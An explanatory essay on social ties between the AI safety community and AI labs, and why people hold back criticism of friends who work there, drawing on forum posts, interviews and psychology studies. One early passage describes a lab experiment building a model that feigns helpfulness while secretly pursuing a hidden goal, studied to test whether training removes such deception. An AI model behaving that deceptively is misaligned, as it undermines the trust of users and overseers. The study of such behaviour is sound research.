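# Why people hold back criticism of friends and colleagues at AI labs, and how that could change

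## How AI labs and their critics came to share a social circle

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their most persistent critics come from the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, nonprofits, funders and writers who work to reduce severe risks from AI, including human extinction. Part of this community works inside the labs, and some of those outside have a spouse, housemate, former colleague or donor with a stake in one. If such a person thinks a lab is behaving recklessly, they may know some of the people responsible socially.

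Much of the community grew out of two other movements. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good using evidence and argument, and its followers put money and careers into improving global health, helping farm animals and reducing risks that could end civilisation. The rationalist community formed around the forum LessWrong and discussed AI risk early. Many people belong to both. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) recounts how AI safety grew from "a hobbyist interest of a few small communities" into a well-funded influence on the press and governments. One researcher who was around in 2015 guesses that at most 30 people then worked on extinction risk from AI. In a field that small, the people who would later run the labs, the funds and the watchdogs could easily all know each other.

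### Safety work and capabilities work

People in the field sort a lab's research into capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, and safety work, which is meant to make them less dangerous. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) describes a meeting about a safety project at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, planned to build a version of Claude, the company's model, that would deceive its users by appearing helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception.

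The distinction is useful but hard to apply to actual people. Anthropic holds that it must build advanced models itself to lead on safety, so its case for safety is also a case for making its models stronger. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and colleagues published a technique in which an AI system learns from human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They presented it as a way to communicate complex goals to machines. Critics within the community reply that it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

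Some people trained in AI safety also go on to work on capabilities. MATS is a training programme for new AI safety researchers, and *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists three graduates who described their current work as capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Three is a tiny number, but it means that blanket criticism of capabilities work will include a few people whom the safety community trained.

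### How the network formed

The ties go back to the founding of DeepMind in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leading figure among the rationalists, hosted an annual conference on AI with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, puts Thiel's stake at about $2.25 million and calls it the company's first significant investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major donor to AI safety, also invested. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

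Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up advanced AI. He also had a hand in getting DeepMind started, by inspiring one of its founders. He later became the best-known pessimist in the field and one of the labs' severest critics.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Two years later, OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It hoped to form relationships with top researchers and help shape OpenAI's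 approach to safety. It also counted existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs in the grant's favour, because they would help the organisations talk to each other.

At least one major funder sought this closeness deliberately, on the theory that people who worry about AI should get close to those who build it. Descriptions of the closeness as an accident or as corruption leave this out. The theory may have been right, but acting on it also meant that the funder's leader now shared responsibility for a lab.

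By then, researchers who cared about safety were already working at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Amodei later co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left in late 2020 with a group of colleagues, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements over AI safety. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) adds that the group thought Altman was putting commercial products ahead of safety research.

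The new company drew heavily on the old circle for staff and money. Many early employees were effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations, and some later hires had worked for the funders. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, then joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic later that year. By 2026 the labs were recruiting well beyond the movement. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists three economists who had recently left academic posts for Google DeepMind or the Anthropic Institute, two philosophers who had gone to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI. Ball said he joined for access, because outsiders cannot see the most important decisions being made. Hashim worries that the labs will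 eventually hire every outside expert capable of thoughtful criticism.

Young researchers meet lab staff before they have a job. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and the British government's AI Security Institute. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security. For many of them, the first senior person to take an interest in their research may have worked at a company they might later want to criticise.

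### How many AI safety workers the labs employ

Nobody outside the labs has a reliable figure for how many AI safety researchers work at them, and two recent estimates are far apart. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post, puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers, of whom roughly 600 do technical research. It places 40 of those technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which is 85 in total, or about one in seven. The counts come from websites and published research, with a fair amount of guessing, and readers objected that the method misses people whose employers do not use the label "AI safety".

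The other estimate comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for a Bloomberg columnist. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports that the firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with 119 of them at Anthropic. Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts and people who protect users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low but declined to provide corrected figures.

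Putting Glass.ai's figure into the forum post's total raises the labs' share of technical safety workers from a seventh to about two fifths. The two counts measure different things, so two fifths is only a rough upper guess. Either way, a large minority of the community works for the companies it worries about, while safety staff are only a few percent of those companies' employees.

### Marriages, houses, old colleagues and investors

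The best-documented personal tie is the marriage of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Their relationship first appears in the public record at the bottom of the 2017 grant write-up, where Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to her and that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised the funder. These ties gave Karnofsky a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias his judgement whether or not it did. The write-up's account of how the funder reached its decision doesn't mention anyone stepping aside because of a conflict. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it went up.

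In later disclosures, Karnofsky has written that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic, that she has pledged 80% of it to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and that she also holds equity in OpenAI. While he was still at the funder, he said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He does not claim that it has no effect on his views, but he objects to people inferring his opinion on a particular question from his marriage, which he says has misled them more than once. He has also said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, which is not what one would expect from his household's finances. But he now works for Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models, so he can no longer criticise those rules as an outsider.

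Housing and parties are harder to document than marriages, and reporters have mostly covered them only briefly. Rationalists regularly gather with technology figures at Lighthaven, a converted hotel complex in Berkeley that *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) describes as their de facto headquarters. Many founders and important researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI came to the earliest gatherings at A.G.I. House, a San Francisco "hacker house", according to a New York Times article excerpted in *Building a machine God* (2026). In October 2026 Marketplace visited a picnic about slowing AI down. The organiser chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that staff from both might one day meet there and work out a deal. The couple of dozen guests came from startups, large technology companies, nonprofits and activist groups, and one had spent more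 than a month protesting outside OpenAI.

Among former colleagues, Leike is a typical case. He co-led the OpenAI team charged with keeping very advanced AI under control, then moved to Anthropic, where he leads alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that some of them met more than a decade ago.

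Some people who have funded work on AI risk have also invested in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, funded efforts to reduce AI risk while his exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in the company. After FTX collapsed, the sale of that stake raised $884 million to repay its customers. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, were also early investors. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so some groups that scrutinise the company may soon apply to its founders for funding.

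Most of these examples involve Anthropic, partly because of what reporters have chosen to look into, but also because the company has by far the deepest roots in EA. Some effective altruists have said they worry that these ties could lead people to criticize Anthropic gently and OpenAI extra harshly.

### Evaluators and journalists

The people whose job is to check on the labs often belong to the same social circle. Beth Barnes leads METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Her contributor's note in the magazine Asterisk, from when the group was still called ARC Evals, lists earlier alignment jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another evaluator, went through MATS with Hubinger of Anthropic as his mentor. There is nothing scandalous about these ties, since few people have the skills to test a frontier model and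 most of them learned those skills at the labs. But it means that evaluators' harsh findings are often about a former employer or teacher.

Some journalists belong to this circle too. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, opens *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Jasmine Sun reports on AI researchers by going to their parties and conferences. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that some of the lab researchers she interviews, always off the record, are friends. Her access depends on that closeness, and it has helped her learn things a stranger would struggle to find out. For example, almost everyone she asked admitted to having no idea what to tell an ordinary 17-year-old about the future.

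### Critics outside the circle

Many critics of AI companies are outside this network. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, regards the AI safety community as part of the problem. In her view, the same people alternate between selling utopia and selling doom, and technology billionaires fund both. The philosopher Émile Torres makes a similar argument in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), describing "doomers" who fear AI and "accelerationists" who want it faster as rival sects of a single futuristic faith. The awkwardness of criticising friends at labs is unlikely to restrain critics like these, so it should be treated as a problem for one network rather than for criticism of AI generally.

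The network consists of several groups, not a single group of friends. A comment on *Survey of AI safety* distinguishes several that care about extinction risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded), the protest group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic. These groups disagree sharply, and an Anthropic employee has said that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA. Any account of how social ties suppress criticism has to allow for how much criticism people still make.

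### What people criticise, and where

"Criticising the labs" can mean several quite different acts, and how much each one hurts the critic personally depends on what they criticise and who hears it.

Criticism can target a company, a role or a person. Wiblin criticised a company's conduct in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, when he attacked Anthropic in late 2026 for quietly promoting a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. Someone who argues that people worried about AI shouldn't take jobs in pretraining is criticising a role, whoever fills it. Criticism of a person concerns what that individual has said or done. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", and commenters within the movement accused her of being evasive, some of them quoting her wedding website as evidence.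 Others, including people who disliked the original remark, thought it was unfair to bring up the wedding website, an objection nobody raises on behalf of a company.

Criticism can be private, within the community or public. Private criticism goes to the person concerned or to a few confidants. Criticism within the community appears on its forums or at its workshops and conferences. LessWrong belongs in this category even though anyone can read it, because its posts are intended for people who share the vocabulary and probably know those involved. Public criticism addresses everyone else, through newspapers, podcasts or social media, and can spread widely. When Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on X in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, the post drew 159 million views, according to Newton.

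People can criticise a lab or a friend who works there, and they can do either in public or in private. Wiblin criticised Anthropic publicly on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that has also recommended jobs at Anthropic. Someone else might tell a friend at Anthropic every month that she should quit, but never publish anything about it.

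## What people in the field say about holding back

Most of the evidence for this pressure comes from people who say they feel it or see it in others. The closest thing to fieldwork is a set of interviews from Berkeley, part of the community's largest hub.

### Interviews in Berkeley

Yulia, an EA Forum user, visited Berkeley in February 2023, after a friend remarked on how hard it was to navigate the Bay Area's "corrupting forces". Yulia formally interviewed fewer than ten people and spoke more casually with about 30. Most of them had some involvement in AI alignment. Yulia turned these conversations into *The Seeker’s Game*, a collection of 23 very short stories based on the experiences of about ten people, who appear under names mostly taken from Shakespeare.

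Two of the stories are about friends at labs. In one, "Othello" suspects that the effects of his friend's work at a lab could be anything from insignificant to the end of civilisation. He doesn't press the matter, because telling a friend that he is destroying the world would be "unbearably awkward" and might endanger the friendship. In the other, "Taurus" has doubts about a deal that gave Anthropic computing power from Google, and wonders what the company promised its investors. He keeps this from his friends at Anthropic because they might doubt that he is on their team, and he doesn't want them to feel that he thinks they work for a bad company. He might also apply for a job there.

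Neither man is sure he is right. Othello doesn't want to go so far while uncertain, and Taurus would speak up if he were confident that the company was bad. So some of this silence is ordinary caution, and people probably should think twice before telling a friend that their job may end the world. But Taurus's doubts were questions, and he didn't need to be certain to ask them.

Nine more stories describe other kinds of self-censorship. "Jupiter" avoids discussing how romantic, social and professional ties within EA might lead to nepotism, partly because he could be talking to someone involved. "Thurio" used to do alignment research at an AI organisation. When people ask about it, he makes a mild remark about leadership instead of saying "management was terrible", because he worries about exaggerating and about damaging relationships in such a small field. "Seyton" doesn't review other people's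 alignment research because he expects long, tedious arguments. In a story under a different heading, "Aaron" has come to think that EA's efforts to recruit and organise new members may do more harm than good. He mostly keeps quiet because a friend he used to do that work with is still trying hard at it, and he doesn't want to trash the friend's efforts.

Months passed before publication, so Yulia labelled each story with how the interviewee's attitude had changed. The interviewees had wholly or partly backed away from five of the six stories about professional self-censorship, but from only one of the five about social self-censorship. They felt more strongly about two of the social stories, including Othello's. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. Taurus had backed away from his story mainly as it applied to friends, and still stood by it for more distant acquaintances.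 If that means he had become franker with his friends, friendship was not the main obstacle in his case and may even have helped.

Yulia included stories because they might be typical or because they were surprising, and acknowledged not knowing how representative they were. Yulia also reported that some interviewees sent back detailed corrections, while others barely commented on gaps Yulia had filled by interpretation. The questions also encouraged stories about holding back. One asked people to share an experience in which they had difficulty voicing their opinion, and almost anyone could think of one.

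A poll attached to the stories was meant to show how common such experiences were. In the first version, readers had to type out the titles of the stories they could relate to. At least one complained that this was too much work, and Yulia replaced it with an easier form but doesn't seem to have published any results, which leaves the comments. One reader had seen, wondered about or experienced things similar to both of the stories about friends at labs, and estimated that more than 80% of their friends were effective altruists or close to the movement. They added that the community also has plenty of healthier-than-average dynamics. Another reader had already worried that having friends at labs would make it harder to criticise those labs, or even to think badly of them.

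### Complaints on the forums

Other people have described the pressure under their own names, usually in anger. In June 2025 Holly Elmore, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, accused effective altruists of having a "serious courage problem". Elmore leads PauseAI US, which organises protests against AI companies. She said she could see fear in people's eyes when they considered going against the companies, and that they were afraid of losing legitimacy and face within the inner circle. When pressed, she said she meant the influential people in the Bay Area and Washington rather than effective altruists everywhere.

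Elmore was reporting what she saw in others, and she was not a detached observer. She felt betrayed by a community she had counted on, and complained that people in it had rejected her grant applications because they disliked protests. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she announced that she will not be friends with anyone who works at an AI lab. This doesn't make her wrong, but she may be quick to mistake disagreement for cowardice.

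The reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is better evidence because he was talking about himself. He said he had struggled a lot with courage, especially while he was at OpenAI. In his view, the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone. He added that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect even people who think they are unaffected. If he is right, the sincere reports of the many people who say they feel no pressure aren't good evidence either. But Kokotajlo was describing life as an employee, and he didn't try to separate the influence of his peers from that of his salary. An outsider with a friend at OpenAI is subject to peer influence but doesn't draw a salary there.

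Others in the discussion agreed at least in part. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the labs when he thinks it improves safety, said that the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause, and he invited insiders to correct him. Chris Leong agreed that many people lacked courage, particularly in AI governance, but doubted that shouting at them would help. The commenter Denkenberger asked whether Elmore had seen any polls. He guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would not support a pause, but would not support the labs' racing or their opposition to regulation either. Elmore cited no poll, but disputed Denkenberger's reading of one prominent researcher's views on pauses.

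An earlier complaint came from Agrippa, a pseudonymous EA Forum user who in 2022 kept meeting capabilities researchers and people who sold AI products. Agrippa thought their work was about the worst thing a person could legally do and had assumed that most effective altruists agreed, yet felt obliged to treat it as normal. Agrippa felt unable even to raise the subject without violating the community's norm of charity, which is to assume that other people have good reasons for what they do. Agrippa compared this to meeting scientists who make viruses more dangerous and having to act as if they weren't frightening. After an evening with some of the people working in AI, Agrippa reported that questions about the ethics of selling it got little more than a shrug.

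Agrippa estimated that at least a fifth of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was terrible, and was most puzzled that this hadn't caused a fierce debate. The replies suggest one reason: several people disagreed. They thought that a job at a lab could be a good way to learn skills for safety work, or that it was useful to have safety-conscious people inside. So while some people who stay silent at a party may be holding back criticism, others may have none.

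Others in the thread agreed with Agrippa, and not all of them found the subject impossible to raise. One resolved to stay cordial with capabilities researchers but tell them that their work was very harmful. Another felt independent enough to criticise large organisations in public, but was less comfortable publicly criticising individual researchers and preferred to try to persuade them. Four years later, someone who had argued against Agrippa conceded that Agrippa had been much closer to the truth, but thought both had been too confident that alignment research and capabilities research could be told apart.

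### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

Ozzie Gooen, who has worked in EA as a manager, board member and grant evaluator, tried in early 2023 to work out which groups in and around the movement find it hard to criticise which others. He relied on his own experience, other people's complaints and management books, and said he was exploring what the problem looked like rather than showing that it was severe. His first approximation was that everyone is at least a little afraid of everyone else.

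Gooen thought that people found it easiest to criticise charities working on global poverty. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, started out with staff who were not friends with the people running the charities they assessed. Organisations concerned with the long-term future, including those working on AI risk, get much less public evaluation. He put this down partly to the cost of evaluation and partly to potential evaluators being social peers of the people they would evaluate. They go to the same conferences, and the thought that a colleague might resent them is scary.

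In Gooen's experience, funders and senior leaders caused the most nervousness. There are few funders and they tend to agree with one another, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban from senior positions. He knew many of them personally and they still made him nervous. Funders themselves rarely criticise an organisation in public, because it looks like bullying, so the only sign that they dislike a project may be that they don't fund it.

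Gooen mentioned the labs only briefly and treated them as a different problem. He thought people in AI safety already argued candidly about strategies and research directions. They disagreed about whether to call out organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind, but he saw the main risk there as public attention and backlash rather than bad feeling within the community. His account is therefore weak evidence that friendship protects the labs. However, he didn't mention Anthropic, where the ties are closest. What he said about evaluators and their peers seems to apply to its staff too, because someone who sees an Anthropic researcher at every conference is in much the same position as someone who sees the head of a small nonprofit there.

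### Criticism that people make anyway

These ties do not silence all criticism of Anthropic on the EA Forum. One writer accuses the company's leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then pushing it without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Another argues that its leading researchers were in effect "moderate accelerationists" from the start. In *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, a third asks why effective altruists are friendly with Anthropic at all, and suspects that many safety advocates won't denounce a company they hope to work for. This is a guess about other people's motives, though Taurus would fit it.

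Some critics are pleasantly surprised by how the community treats them. The philosopher behind the blog Ineffective Altruism said in reply to Gooen that effective altruists kept inviting him to speak at their events and took criticism better than many other communities he belonged to. He had still been frightened at times. He criticized the movement's ideas, so his experience is weak evidence of how a friend at a lab would react.

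Nearly all of this criticism is about companies, their leaders or a movement, and most of it is in writing. Someone can publish a harsh post about Anthropic and then say nothing about it to an acquaintance who works there. Lovkush, a blogger interested in AI safety, saw the best counterexample at a house party. The host, a member of the AI safety community, was telling another guest that capabilities research at a frontier lab was evil, given the risk of catastrophe. Lovkush then found out that the guest did capabilities research at Anthropic.

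The researcher took it well. Lovkush thought this was partly temperament and partly that the researcher had been exposed to AI safety circles and would have heard such arguments before. The researcher didn't want to repeat the standard positions, but mentioned that Anthropic made products that people found valuable and paid for. Lovkush thought this was a weak justification for risking catastrophe. The host later asked for a correction, saying the remark was closer to saying that people who work at frontier labs are committing an evil act, although they don't seem to be evil people.

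Later in the evening, Lovkush suggested that the researcher talk to somebody every six months about whether to stay in the job. The researcher at first thought this would feel like an inquisition, then seemed to accept that it would be useful. Lovkush then asked whether an AI system could cause human extinction within the next few decades, and the researcher immediately answered, "Yes, of course." They parted without exchanging contact details, and Lovkush doubted that the six-monthly conversations would ever happen.

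At least once, someone said what Othello found unbearably awkward, and the evening carried on. But the host's directness shocked Lovkush, which suggests that it was unusual even in a circle where the opinion was common. Lovkush also admits to an extremely shaky memory of the conversations, and nobody has published the researcher's side.

### The missing survey

There seems to be no published survey on whether AI safety workers hold back criticism of labs or of friends who work at them. AE Studio surveyed about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers, but on demographics, personality and views about the community and its work. The organisers of a 2026 summit for leaders in the field asked about extinction risk, timelines and priorities. Gooen ran Twitter polls to go with his account, but described them as hasty and very biased because they mainly reached his followers.

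The closest attempt is *"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026), which asked junior staff at AI safety organisations to complete a four-minute anonymous survey on what they keep from their seniors and why. It cited an older study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from a supervisor. No results have appeared so far, and the survey is only about silence within safety organisations. It would cover a junior evaluator's fear of correcting her boss, but not her reluctance to tell a friend at OpenAI to quit.

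Academic research has a similar gap. *Power and Play* (2024) studied how teams at companies discuss the ethics of AI. One participant described large meetings where colleagues greeted new technology with a stream of thumbs-up emojis, which made it hard to speak out. Another felt she needed a "significant enough concern" before raising an issue at all. This is good evidence that enthusiasm can discourage criticism without anyone forbidding it. But these were employees talking about their own company's technology in front of their colleagues, and an outsider at a party has different things to lose.

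More testimony of the same kind would not show how common holding back is. Somebody who has decided not to upset a friend at Anthropic has little reason to say so on a forum that the friend reads. The people who describe the pressure in public are often committed critics, like Elmore, or have already left a lab, like Kokotajlo. They have usually already faced the social consequences of speaking out, and they may have good reasons to think that others secretly agree with them. Yulia's anonymous interviews partly avoid this problem, but ten people could have such stories whether almost everyone in Berkeley holds back or hardly anyone does.

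An absence of complaints is no more informative. Gooen had been around several group houses that officially asked victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, so the people running many of the houses assumed that all was well. He later learned of serious incidents whose victims hadn't trusted those people. The stakes there were far higher than in an awkward conversation about someone's job, but a lab employee whose friends have never objected to their work could easily make the same mistake.

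People who speak freely can also misjudge how freely others speak. A software engineer who had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong wrote in early 2023 that they were surprised each time someone admitted to keeping quiet, usually for fear of annoying a funder. The engineer thought people overestimated the danger, but noticed that it was easy to be brave with savings, a family in Los Angeles and a good chance of another job in industry.

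## How friendship changes what people think and what they say

No one seems to have run an experiment on people with friends at AI labs, but psychologists have studied for decades why people keep unwelcome opinions to themselves. Their work helps to separate two effects of friendship that look the same from outside. Friendship can stop people from voicing a criticism they already hold, or from forming it at all. People who hold a criticism back know they are doing so and might admit it in an anonymous interview, as "Taurus" did in Berkeley, while those who never formed one would truthfully say that they feel no pressure.

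### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Earlier work had suggested that people dislike delivering bad news, though perhaps only because they worried about how it would make them look. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes how Rosen and Tesser tried to rule out other explanations, including the messenger's relationship with the recipient and any obvious reward or punishment for speaking. Participants heard that a stranger in the same study should phone home for good or bad news, and were less likely to pass on the whole message when the news was bad.

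People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have no friendship to lose. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field test in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, people who found the cards returned more of those carrying good news than bad, but only when the message was important. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people, in which messengers were just as reluctant by text or email as face to face. The results fit a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a worry about looking bad.

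Someone who tells a friend that her work is reckless is in a worse position than any of these messengers, because the critic is the source of the bad news. A person who passes on bad news from home didn't cause it and can sympathise. Tesser and Rosen later reported that people share bad news more readily with uninvolved third parties than with the person it concerns. Posting about Anthropic on a forum, instead of raising the matter with a friend there, would fit this pattern.

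### Protecting friends who do wrong

*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies, with 2,847 participants, of what people would do if someone close to them committed a crime. In the first, described in *When people close to us behave immorally* (Warren, 2019), participants named nine people, ranging from distant acquaintances, such as a postal worker, to people they were close to, such as a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each person commit a crime, as minor as illegally downloading a file or as serious as burglary, and then being questioned by a police officer. Participants were more willing to lie for the people they were close to, and this difference was largest for the most serious crimes.

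In three further studies, participants generally rated the crimes of people close to them as just as immoral as those of distant acquaintances, but the closeness changed what they would tell the police. They thought that lying was in their own interest, and they justified it by saying that they would deal with the offender themselves. In *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, Sowden writes that people were more honest when they thought about the dilemma in the third person, using their own name instead of "I".

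These were predictions, and the researchers suspected that people would lie even more often in real life. The widening gap for serious crimes would be alarming if it carried over to a field concerned with extinction, but it may not. A more serious crime also means a longer prison sentence for the friend, whereas criticising a friend's employer doesn't send the friend to prison.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked how likely people would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 from a tip jar to fatally stabbing a shopkeeper. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), and imagined each offence with four different culprits. Averaged over all seven offences, their willingness to report fell steadily as the culprit got closer to them:

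| Participants | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 5.32 | 5.02 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| 142 | 5.42 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| 151 | 5.23 | 4.89 | 4.09 | 3.74 |

In two groups of 142 and 151 participants, people were about one point less willing to report a friend than a stranger on a seven-point scale, a clear drop but far from total silence. Participants had first written short essays, some on why fairness matters more than loyalty and others on the reverse. In the larger group, those who praised fairness scored 4.34 for reporting a friend, against 3.84 for those who praised loyalty. The essays made hardly any difference to reporting a stranger, so loyalty seems to affect reporting mainly when the wrongdoer is a friend.

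Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a time when someone they knew did something wrong. Those who had reported it rated fairness at 8.0 out of 10 as a reason for their decision and loyalty at 4.7. Those who had kept quiet rated loyalty at 7.6 and fairness at 4.5. People were probably justifying their choices after the fact to some extent, since loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear.

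The last of their studies came closest to real behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote an essay on either fairness or loyalty among their fellow online workers. They then saw a shoddy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend banning that person from future studies. The fairness group was harsher, scoring 4.36 against the loyalty group's 3.72. But the previous participant was a fictional stranger, so the result is weak evidence about how people treat real friends.

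Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) point out that whistleblowers can also feel loyal both to the colleague they would expose and to the society that would benefit. In three studies with 929 participants, how abstractly people thought about such a dilemma affected whether they would report, but only when loyalty was on their minds. Divided loyalty describes many people in AI safety better than a contest between loyalty and fairness does. They care about both their friend and everyone the technology might kill, but the friend is the one they spend time with.

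People seem to be poor judges of how much loyalty influences them. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a follow-up survey of 150 workers. Participants underestimated how closely loyalty and concern for others were linked to whistleblowing, and overestimated the role of organisational factors. This supports Kokotajlo's warning that people who think social pressure doesn't affect them may be wrong.

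These studies all concern telling a third party, and telling the friend directly may be different. Across five experiments with 2,170 participants, *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) found that people wanted the authorities to punish someone close to them less, but were more likely to confront and punish that person themselves. So friendship may move some criticism into private rather than suppress it, and lab employees may hear more of it than outsiders realise. That would be good for the employees' consciences, but it wouldn't help a policymaker who relies on independent experts to say publicly what they think of a lab.

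### When silence makes sense for each person

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Ana has a friend, Ben, who does pretraining research at a lab, and she is wondering whether to tell him that he should leave. She speaks if

p × B > R + J

where p is the chance that speaking changes something, B is the benefit to her if it does, R is the expected cost to the relationship and J is the expected cost to her career or funding.

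The following numbers are invented, and dollars are a convenient unit. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Ben would leave because of what Ana says, and that his leaving would make the world very slightly safer, which is worth $100 to her. Then p × B is $2. She thinks there is a 10% chance of losing a friendship that she values at $5,000, so R is $500. She adds $100 for J, because an employer might one day ask Ben for his opinion of her. R and J total $600, far more than $2, so she talks about something else.

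Suppose 1,000 people are in Ana's position, each with a different friend at a lab, and each gains $100 whenever any of those friends leaves. If they all speak, about 20 of the friends will leave. Each person then gains $2,000 at a cost of $600, and is $1,400 better off than if everyone had kept quiet. But each would do better still by letting the other 999 have the awkward conversations. If they all reason this way, nobody speaks and nobody gains. Economists call this a collective action problem.

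The example assumes Ana is entirely selfish, which is odd for a community full of effective altruists. If she cared about the other 999 people as much as herself, B would be $100,000 and p × B would be $2,000, so she would speak. If she gave their gains a quarter of the weight of her own, p × B would be about $500, just short of the $600 cost. A moderately altruistic person's decision can therefore depend on R. If the true chance of losing Ben were 2% rather than 10%, R would be $100 and the total cost $200, so she ought to speak.

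The model leaves out some good reasons for waiting. Ben is more likely to listen to Ana than to a stranger, and if she annoys him now, she may lose the chance to persuade him later, when a more dangerous AI model is nearly finished. But someone who dreads the conversation can always think of a better moment for it. Ana may also be wrong about the benefit, B, which could be negative if a less careful researcher would replace Ben.

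### Do people overestimate the cost?

In several experiments, honest conversations have gone better than people expected. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or attentive to how they communicated in every conversation for three days, while others only imagined doing so. Honesty was more pleasant, made people feel more connected to others and did less harm to their relationships than people expected. In laboratory experiments, participants who discussed difficult personal questions or gave negative feedback to someone close to them overestimated how badly the other person would react.

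Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* reports that the researchers defined honesty as speaking in line with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings. A person could probably do that for three days without ever raising the hardest subject with the friend it concerned. The feedback experiment is closer to Ana's problem.

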